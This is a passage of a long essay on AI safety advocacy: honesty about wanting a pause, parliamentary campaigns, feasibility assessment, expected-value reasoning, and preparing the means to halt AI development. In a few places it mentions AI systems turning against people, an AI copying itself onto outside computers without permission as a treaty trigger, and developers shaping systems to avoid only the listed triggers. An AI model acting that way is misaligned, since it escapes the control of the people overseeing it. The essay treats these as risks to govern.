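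The effect of candour also depends on when advocates speak. In a reply to Soares, an author of a policy report written mostly in 2023 recalls strong resistance to including the words "extinction" and even "AGI". By 2025, they say, whole government offices took the subject seriously, and advocates could be honest without losing influence. Soares grants in a footnote that candour's success in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

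Attention did not rise steadily afterwards either. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced a March interview with Soares by observing that the public had moved on. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They cited AI agents that had hacked companies, so events probably influenced their language more than advocates' courage did.

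### Blunt briefings in the British Parliament

The campaign group ControlAI provides a larger test. Leticia García Martínez, one of its advisers, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and calls the approach "clear, honest, and direct" in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the group reported by 5 May 2026 that 125 supporters from several parties had signed a statement calling superintelligence an extinction risk and asking for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill followed. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports that Luciana Berger, a member of the Lords, was leading the effort by July.

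Even if all 125 supporters sit in the two Houses of Parliament, they make up fewer than one in ten members. The politicians who accepted a meeting may already have been worried, and no comparison group received a gentler briefing. But the campaign refutes the forecast that politicians will not put their names to the word "extinction". Each new supporter also made the next easier to find, because members saw colleagues they trusted taking part (ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*).

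The British statement is frank about the danger, but its request for binding regulation is moderate, since such regulation could fall well short of a halt. ControlAI's Canadian campaign goes further and calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence. According to the AI Governance Tracker, more than 30 members of parliament and senators backed that call. These are signatures, not votes on a law, but they show that a campaign can make a bold request and still have respectable allies.

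### Why some advocates ask for less

Suppose an advocate tells a senator, "I want a pause, but I'm willing to negotiate." An opponent can quote the first half and say that the advocate wants to throw away America's lead in technology. The senator may then see an audit bill as the first step towards a halt, and the advocate may not get a second meeting to explain. Saying "We only want basic reporting" gives opponents much less to attack.

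Advocates do risk being quoted, but silence only partly protects them. Opponents attacked SB 1047 fiercely even though it paused nothing. Many advocates have also already published their views, so an opponent can find an old essay calling for a halt and present the audit bill as a disguise for one. The first version of Clare's 2023 post, with its "Well, exactly", could easily have been used this way. Someone with a public record is probably safer stating the larger wish and explaining why the bill is worth passing without it.

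Some advocates have a better reason for not calling for a halt. They aren't sure they would support the halt they'd get. In a comment on Soares's post, one reader who puts the chance of disaster at about 25% said that a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures worse, and compared it to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and did not get the replacement they wanted. Another reader replied that people with this worry often tell outsiders that stopping is naive, without adding that they would support stopping if it could be done well. The first reader agreed, and now tries to say both.

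### Falsehood, silence and choosing what to work on

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different acts as the same. The example in the table is an advocate who would prefer a worldwide halt but is meeting a senator about audits.

| Act | What the advocate does | Does it mislead the senator? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a false view | Says "A halt would be a mistake" | Yes, if the senator believes it |
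| Staying silent | Explains the audit bill and never mentions a halt | Only if the senator would expect to hear about one |
| Choosing what to work on | Says "I'd prefer a halt, but I'm here about audits because I think they can pass" | No |

An Effective Altruism Forum reader defends campaigning for a less preferred policy because it is more achievable, using the example of someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 but campaigns for $15. This is honest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20.

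Silence is harder to judge because nobody can say everything. Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, gives the example of a person who takes iron supplements once a week. Most people who meet him wrongly assume that he doesn't, but he hasn't deceived them. Filan refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to tell them what is relevant. By that standard, a doctor who guesses that her patient would refuse surgery misleads him if she recommends a diet without mentioning that surgery would work better. The patient came to find out what would work best, and he might have agreed to the surgery.

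How much an advocate's silence misleads depends on how candid the listener assumes advocates are. Suppose a senator's aide thinks there is a 50% chance that a safety researcher wants a worldwide halt, and that 80% of researchers who want one would say so. If the researcher talks only about audits, the aide should lower the estimate to 0.1 / 0.6, about 17%. But if only 10% of researchers who want a halt would say so, the correct figure is 0.45 / 0.95, about 47%. A researcher who knows how guarded colleagues are, and knows that the aide doesn't, can expect to leave a false impression by talking only about audits.

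*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the original accusation by one of its authors, extends the word "lie" to anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. Most people would call some of this misleading rather than lying, and the broad definition makes it easy to accuse people of lying when they only ran out of time. But a rule against false sentences alone is too weak. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* argues that people who want to mislead but refuse to lie will drift towards the nearest kind of deception their rule allows. *Deep Honesty* adds that listeners can trust such people only shallowly, because they still have to work out what those people really believe.

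### Karnofsky's disclosure

Karnofsky's 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* is a good example of advocating a modest policy while being open about preferring a stronger one. Karnofsky was promoting conditional pauses, and people had asked whether he favoured an immediate one. He answered that ideally the world would pause now, perhaps for decades. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if companies built powerful AI soon on something like their present course. He also disclosed his financial interest.

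He then explained why he worked on conditional pauses instead. He said that companies' promises were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter. He also thought that at least someone should campaign for a full pause, if only to learn how many people would support it.

Karnofsky wrote partly because people might take his silence for opposition. That risk is greater for a prominent person, since officials notice what he leaves out. But he made his disclosure in a forum essay, so a legislator who read only a company's safety policy would not have seen it. Karnofsky could have gone further by making sure the proposals themselves stated that some of their designers considered them second best.

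### Who is speaking

Campaigners have the strongest reason to state their full demand, since supporters need to know what they are joining. A former PauseAI staff member commented on Soares's post that they had expected people to join over other complaints about AI and accept the argument about extinction later. They got organisers to share PauseAI's material in a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to AI, but nobody took it up. They now think PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does.

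A civil servant who keeps quiet in public misleads few people, because everyone knows that officials speak for their ministers. But an official advising a minister in private should include a joint halt among the options, even if the minister would never choose it, and should assess its merits and its prospects separately. Leaving it out would make the minister's decision for her.

Company employees risk their jobs by speaking candidly. *On Lies and Liars* treats punishment for honesty as a strong sign that an employee should leave, but a company may become more reckless if all its candid staff leave. Employees can also speak together, as more than 1,300 did in July 2026. Some can speak alone, as Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did in a reply to Leahy and Alfour. He said he would press a magic button that stopped progress towards artificial general intelligence for 50 years,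 but he opposed campaigning for a general pause, which he thought would make poor policy.

Chief executives have less excuse for understating their fears. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, objected that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then spoke only of "significant harm to the world". Later that month he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

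Scientists and other expert witnesses should give listeners their best estimate and say how unsure they are. At another Senate hearing in 2023, Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, was asked about catastrophic risks from AI and said he didn't know. Some readers of the post thought this evasive, but one pointed out that the senator had ended by asking about timing. Eli Tyre suggested a better answer, that such forecasts are very difficult but the worries seem credible. A scientist can give that answer without recommending any policy, and can add a view on a pause if she makes clear that her view also depends on politics and values.

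### Dividing the work among groups

One group could demand a halt while another asks for audits. Then no advocate has to make both requests to the same senator, and each group can hire staff who believe in its message. The radical flank experiments give little reason to expect that one group's bold aims alone will make the moderate group more popular, but dividing the requests may still save time and avoid confusion.

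Having one group ask for audits and another ask for a halt doesn't remove the problem of honesty, because what one group says affects how officials see the other. If the group asking for audits calls a halt a fringe idea while privately favouring it, it makes the halt's supporters look fewer than they are. Legislators who already misjudge how many people agree with them may then keep quiet too. The group asking for audits can avoid this by saying that it takes no position on a halt and that some of its staff would support one.

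Sooner or later a senator will ask the moderate group whether audits would be enough. If its staff think audits would not be enough, they should say so and explain what audits would still achieve. A few senators may lose interest, but one who voted for audits believing they would solve the problem would have little reason to take the next warning seriously.

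## How can a plan take account of feasibility without being ruled by it?

An advocate who honestly tells every senator that she wants a worldwide halt still has to decide how to spend the year. Forecasts matter for that decision, because the months she spends on an audit law leave little time for a treaty. But if she always works on whatever is most likely to pass, she ignores how much good each policy would do. It helps to judge each policy's value and its chance of passing separately, then combine the two.

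### Two scales instead of one

An ordinary Delphi survey tries to bring a panel of experts towards an agreed forecast. In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the *policy Delphi*, a version for policy questions that tries to bring out the strongest arguments on each side. Linstone and Turoff explain in their 1975 handbook that a question about goals has no overall experts, "only advocates and referees". So after the panel members give their views anonymously, the committee that asked for them still has to decide.

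Panellists rate each proposal's desirability and feasibility on separate four-point scales. They also rate its importance and their confidence in the arguments. The scales have no neutral midpoint, so panellists must either take a side or give no judgement. As in other Delphi surveys, they can revise their answers after seeing the rest of the panel's ratings and reasons. Sustainability Methods, an online guide for researchers, describes questionnaires that ask separately about the likelihood of a situation, the desirability of a goal and the feasibility of a policy, typically with 10 to 30 participants.

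The ratings are most useful when we compare them person by person. Suppose a panel of 20 considers a joint American and Chinese limit on the largest training runs. Ten members think it desirable, and six of them call it feasible. The other ten think it undesirable, and only one of them calls it feasible. The organisers can't tell from this who is right, but they know to ask the opponents what specifically would stop the two governments, and to ask the six supporters how they would overcome those obstacles. If the organisers had asked only "Do you support this?", they would have seen an even split and learned nothing about the reasons for it.

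Turoff's feasibility scale mixes what people could achieve if they tried with a forecast of whether they will try. He defines a "definitely feasible" option as one that needs no further research, faces no political roadblocks and is acceptable to the public. A panel on AI policy would therefore need a third scale for the chance of adoption by a stated date, and would have to specify who is meant to act.

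In a 2023 survey, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts on AI safety and governance how strongly they agreed that leading laboratories should take each of 50 measures. Nearly all agreed that laboratories should commission outside audits of their models. Because the survey used a single scale, an expert who thought audits were an excellent idea that companies would never accept could not record both opinions.

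### Naming the barriers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, breaks feasibility down further. Its 2018 report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C assessed options such as solar power and carbon capture on six dimensions: geophysical, environmental, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. For each dimension, the panel recorded whether the evidence pointed to barriers. It declined to give a single answer on whether the world could stay below 1.5°C.

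A similar exercise for a joint American and Chinese limit on training runs would leave out the first two dimensions, since geology and ecology don't constrain such a limit. On the technological dimension, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, estimates in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare to one another. Verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. The table gives one possible assessment.

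| Dimension | Main barrier | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Nobody has tested the devices against a state that is trying to cheat | Trials between allies, then between rivals |
| Economic | AI companies and their investors would lose expected income | Letting companies go on selling access to existing models |
| Socio-cultural | Many officials in each country expect the other to cheat | Small agreements that both sides keep, such as a hotline for AI incidents |
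| Institutional | No inspectorate exists that both governments would trust with their secrets | Checks that reveal less, or inspectors from several neutral countries |

Averaging the four rows would be a mistake, because cheap and reliable devices are no use if both governments refuse to let anyone install them.

Some critics of feasibility assessment in climate policy say that it can narrow ambition, because assessors start from present institutions and attitudes, and options that would change these look infeasible. Many climate models assumed that people would later remove vast amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, which allowed slower emissions cuts now. In 2016, the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called this an unjust and high-stakes gamble. Caution about new technology can also be mistaken. For years the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual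 solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept growing.

In 2023, an assessor could have listed the opposition of laboratory leaders as a barrier to any AI slowdown, but by the autumn of 2026 several of those leaders were asking for one. The criticism is therefore a good reason to put a date on each barrier and record who could remove it and what removing it would require. It is a much weaker reason to stop naming barriers, because campaigners need to know which barrier is blocking them before they can work on it.

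### What advocacy changes

Once we have separate estimates of value and likelihood, there is a standard way to combine them. Let *V* be the value of an outcome compared with no new policy, *p* its probability without the campaign, and *p′* its probability with it. The value of the campaign is the sum, over all the outcomes it might affect, of

(*p′* − *p*) × *V*.

Carlsmith also says in a footnote that restraint may be worth trying to bring about even if it is very unlikely. Whether it is worth trying depends on how much the effort would raise the probability of restraint, how valuable success would be, and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere.

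Suppose a group can campaign for either a treaty or a modest law. The treaty is worth 100, but the campaign might also help pass a harmful partial version worth −40. The modest law is worth 10. These numbers are invented.

| Campaign | Outcome | Value | Change in probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Full treaty | 100 | From 2% to 5% | +3.0 |
| Treaty | Harmful partial version | −40 | Up 3 points | −1.2 |
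| Modest law | Modest law | 10 | From 40% to 60% | +2.0 |

The treaty campaign has a net value of 1.8, so the group should work on the modest law. But if the treaty campaign made the harmful version only 1 point likelier, its net value would be 2.6 and it would be the better choice, even though the treaty would still fail 95 times out of 100. The two campaigns would be equally good if the treaty campaign made the harmful version 2.5 points likelier. The group already knows that the treaty almost certainly won't pass, so a commentator would help it far more by explaining what Congress would cut from the treaty.

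Kokotajlo's figures show how an unlikely plan can be worth pursuing. He and his colleagues think that their preferred agreement between the United States and China, or something like it, has a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. If we treat that as at least a 50% chance of the same catastrophe, each percentage point added to the agreement's probability lowers the overall risk by at least 0.35 points. By the same calculation, someone who thinks the danger is tiny would see almost no benefit in pursuing the agreement, and would be right to put their effort elsewhere.

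Such calculations can easily mislead. The treaty's 3-point gain is a guess that no poll could check, while the group might base its estimate for the modest law on a count of votes. If the campaign raised the treaty's chances only from 2% to 2.3%, the first row would fall from 3.0 to 0.3. A group that compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated. It can correct for this by lowering the estimates that have the least evidence.

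A rough check is to assume that equal effort multiplies the odds of each policy by the same factor. Moving the law from 40% to 60% multiplies its odds by 2.25. The same factor would move the treaty from 2% to about 4.4%, not 5%. If the harmful version also becomes 1 percentage point more likely, the treaty campaign is worth about 2.0, the same as the law. The treaty's apparent advantage came from assuming that its odds were easier to shift.

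The outcomes also affect one another. Suppose that passing the law would raise the treaty's chance by 5 points, because the government would have trained inspectors. The campaign makes the law 20 points likelier, so it adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to the treaty's chance, which is worth another 1.0. If Congress instead believed that the law had solved the problem, the treaty's chance might halve from 2% to 1%, but that would lower the campaign's expected value by only 0.2. The loss is small because the treaty was already unlikely, so worries about complacency matter more when the ambitious policy has a fair chance.

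Very large values cause a different problem. If the treaty is worth a million, any campaign that claims to add a hundredth of a percentage point to its chances will beat every ordinary law. Supporters of a treaty to prevent extinction can easily reason this way. They should look just as hard for tiny chances that the treaty leads to disaster, such as a war over enforcement or a tyranny that uses the inspectors. If such disasters are about as likely and as bad, they cancel out the gain.

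### Plans for different amounts of political will

People can also use forecasts to choose which plan to follow in which circumstances, without using them to judge which plan is best. In October 2025 Greenblatt sorted plans for keeping AI under human control by how much political will they need. Plan A assumes a strong international agreement that gains perhaps ten years. Plan B assumes an American government that treats its lead in AI as a top national security priority, which might gain one to three years. In Plan C only the leading company is willing, and it uses a lead of some months to work on safety. In Plan D the leading company takes little interest, and a few employees do what they can with a small share of its computing power.

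Greenblatt also helped to write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It uses the letters slightly differently. As Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare, Plan D is a race at full speed. Plan C slows down only as far as the American lead over China allows, which he puts at about six months. Plan B also slows China against its will, through measures ranging from export controls to missile strikes. The scenario adds a Plan S, for shutting everything down. It recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments verify a slower pace of development, publish all research on training AI, and put off superintelligence until 2040.

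| Plan | Who has to be willing | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| A | Both governments | The deal collapses after years in which computing power has piled up |
| B | The American government | China hides its projects or strikes back |
| C | The leading company | Its lead is shorter than the safety work needs |
| D (Greenblatt's version) | A few employees | Managers overrule them, or their methods cost too much |
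| S | Nearly every government | The ban doesn't last, and nobody has used the time well |

If Plan A collapsed, the world could be worse off than before. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times faster. If the deal broke down over Taiwan, for example, the race would restart at that higher speed. The scenario's remedy is to build the new data centers where the other side could easily destroy them. That only works if each government believes the other would attack only data centers.

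Even people who hope for a lot of political will have reason to prepare for having little. *Ten people on the inside* suggests researching safety techniques that a company could use on a small budget, and finding ways for a careful company that has fallen behind to share its results with the careless leader. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice for a responsible company in Plan C, including how its decisions should change if events turn out differently. Such work helps most if the political will never arrives. A group could divide its effort according to how likely each level of political will is and how much preparation would improve the outcome.

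A detailed scenario can easily blur aims and forecasts. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a criticism by the researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the scenario. Ngo argued that because the scenario is an optimistic forecast, readers cannot tell which events the writers recommend and which they included for realism. One of the writers answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two, though many readers will not read it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets showing almost no serious American regulation before the deal with China. He now thinks strict rules at home would be easier to get and would make a deal more likely. He found this flaw after writing the plan out year by year, a practice he calls "scenario scrutiny".

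Greenblatt calls Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because he thinks that incomplete or badly executed versions would still do good. If he is right, the partial version that the worked example treats as harmful would have a positive value, and the case for the treaty campaign would be much stronger. To reduce the problem of second best, campaigners can ask whether each part of an ambitious proposal would help if Congress passed only that part. A rule requiring companies to publish how they train their models would probably help on its own.

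### Duties to make a policy feasible later

The philosopher Pablo Gilabert argues that people can have *dynamic duties*, which are duties to expand what they are able to do. If a just arrangement is not feasible today, they may still owe it to others to take steps that would make it feasible. This softens the principle that "ought" implies "feasible". A government that could not run an enforceable treaty next month has no duty to do so, but it may have a duty to start building inspection devices now.

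Nuclear test bans show how a plan can take account of feasibility without being ruled by it. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, partly because monitors had trouble telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Bell observes in *Climate Negotiations* that the treaty required only the verification that was technically possible at the time, and that a comprehensive ban took 33 more years. During those years the American government funded a large research programme on detecting explosions and a worldwide network of seismic stations. By 1996 monitors could detect much smaller tests. The research did not remove the political barrier, and the comprehensive treaty has still not entered into force because several states, including the United States and China,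 have not ratified it.

The partial treaty was worth having in its own right because it reduced the harm to people's health from radioactive fallout. It may also have delayed the full ban by ending the kind of testing that frightened the public most. Bell reasonably treats it as a success, but a campaigner in 1963 who cared only about ending the arms race might have disagreed.

The main weakness of dynamic duties is that they have no natural deadline, so a minister can always say that the government is working to make a treaty feasible. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If he is even roughly right, governments have much less time than they had with nuclear testing, and a programme that took 33 years would come too late. Legislators could ask for something they can check, such as a demonstration by the end of 2027 in which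 Chinese and American engineers test the same device on a working data center, and require the minister to explain if the date passes without one.

New abilities can also serve other purposes. A government that learns to track every AI chip to enforce a treaty could also track the chips of a company it dislikes. The duty to build an ability therefore includes some duty to limit it, which a government could meet, for example, if the law that funds the tracking expires unless Congress renews it.

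### Preparing the means to stop

Carlsmith particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to slow AI development in case stronger evidence of danger appears. As with conditional pauses, people can agree on this without agreeing on how large the danger is. Amodei calls a pause undesirable, but he signed the July letter requesting such tools.

The components are fairly ordinary. Rodriguez and Cox list devices that verify what chips are doing, chip tracking, whistleblower protections and more AI expertise inside government. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use, for example, 80% of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20% for research, a limit the government could tighten later. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work on AI governance, recommend that governments build an "off switch" and then halt. According to *We need breadth-first AI safety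 plans*, their report shows that this strategy depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives.

Preparing to stop AI development can be valuable even if nobody expects to stop it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that clear evidence of danger will appear, and that stopping would then be worth 100. If that evidence appeared, governments would have a 10% chance of managing to stop without preparation and a 50% chance with it. The preparation is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8. If it also brought a 10% chance of an abuse that did 30 worth of harm, it would still be worth 5. A forecast that no government will stop AI development this year doesn't affect this calculation much, because the preparation is for a year when opinion has changed.

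This strategy would most clearly fail if everyone built the means to stop AI training and nobody used them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement in the scenario has no procedures for making decisions. Someone has to be able to decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop, and two rival governments could argue about that for months while companies kept training. The governments could agree beforehand on a short list of events that would trigger a temporary stop, such as an AI system copying itself onto outside computers without permission. Each side would know what it had agreed to, but developers might prepare their systems to avoid only the listed events.

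A government might also use the brakes for bad reasons. Better tools would make it easier to enforce orders like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026, whether or not there were good reasons for the orders. Brakes could also encourage companies to go faster if their leaders assumed someone would stop them in time.

The tools may also go out of date. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that safety advocates should prepare for the unlikely case in which political will suddenly appears, and that Plan A would waste the opportunity. Restricting data centers doesn't help much if researchers keep publishing ideas until someone can build a dangerous system on modest hardware, so the commenter wanted penalties for spreading such research. One of the scenario's writers was open to stricter measures if the will for them appeared, but worried that limits on speech would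 make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had the best algorithms, each could use them without the other knowing.

### When to plan around a forecast

A campaigner should plan around a hard constraint for as long as it lasts. If no instrument can find small research projects hidden in ordinary offices, a treaty that depends on finding them will fail no matter how many governments sign it. She could support research on such instruments, but she should not ask for a treaty that assumes they exist.

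The less time or influence people have, the more sense it makes for them to treat other people's choices as fixed. An advisory panel that reports to Congress in six weeks cannot wait for public opinion to change, so it should recommend something legislators could pass now and say in the same report what it would recommend with more time. A lobbyist with two allies in the Senate is unlikely to change what Beijing expects of Washington, but she may be able to add a reporting rule to a bill that is already moving.

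She should also take a forecast of failure seriously when failing would do serious harm. If a pause campaign would most likely lead to a one-country ban that sends researchers abroad, a low chance of the full treaty is a strong reason to choose another campaign or redesign the proposal. The same low chance matters much less if the bill would most likely just fail in committee.

Forecasts deserve less weight when they are mostly about what the person hearing them will do, or when they would come true only because enough legislators or governments believed them. A Senate majority leader who reads that an AI treaty has a 3% chance of ratification should ask what the chance would be if she supported it. Forecasts also deserve less weight when there is time to change the barrier, when the first steps would be useful even if the rest never followed, and when trying takes little effort. A diplomat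 who spends an afternoon asking her Chinese counterpart what kind of inspection Beijing would accept risks little, even if she thinks there is a 97% chance that the answer will be none.
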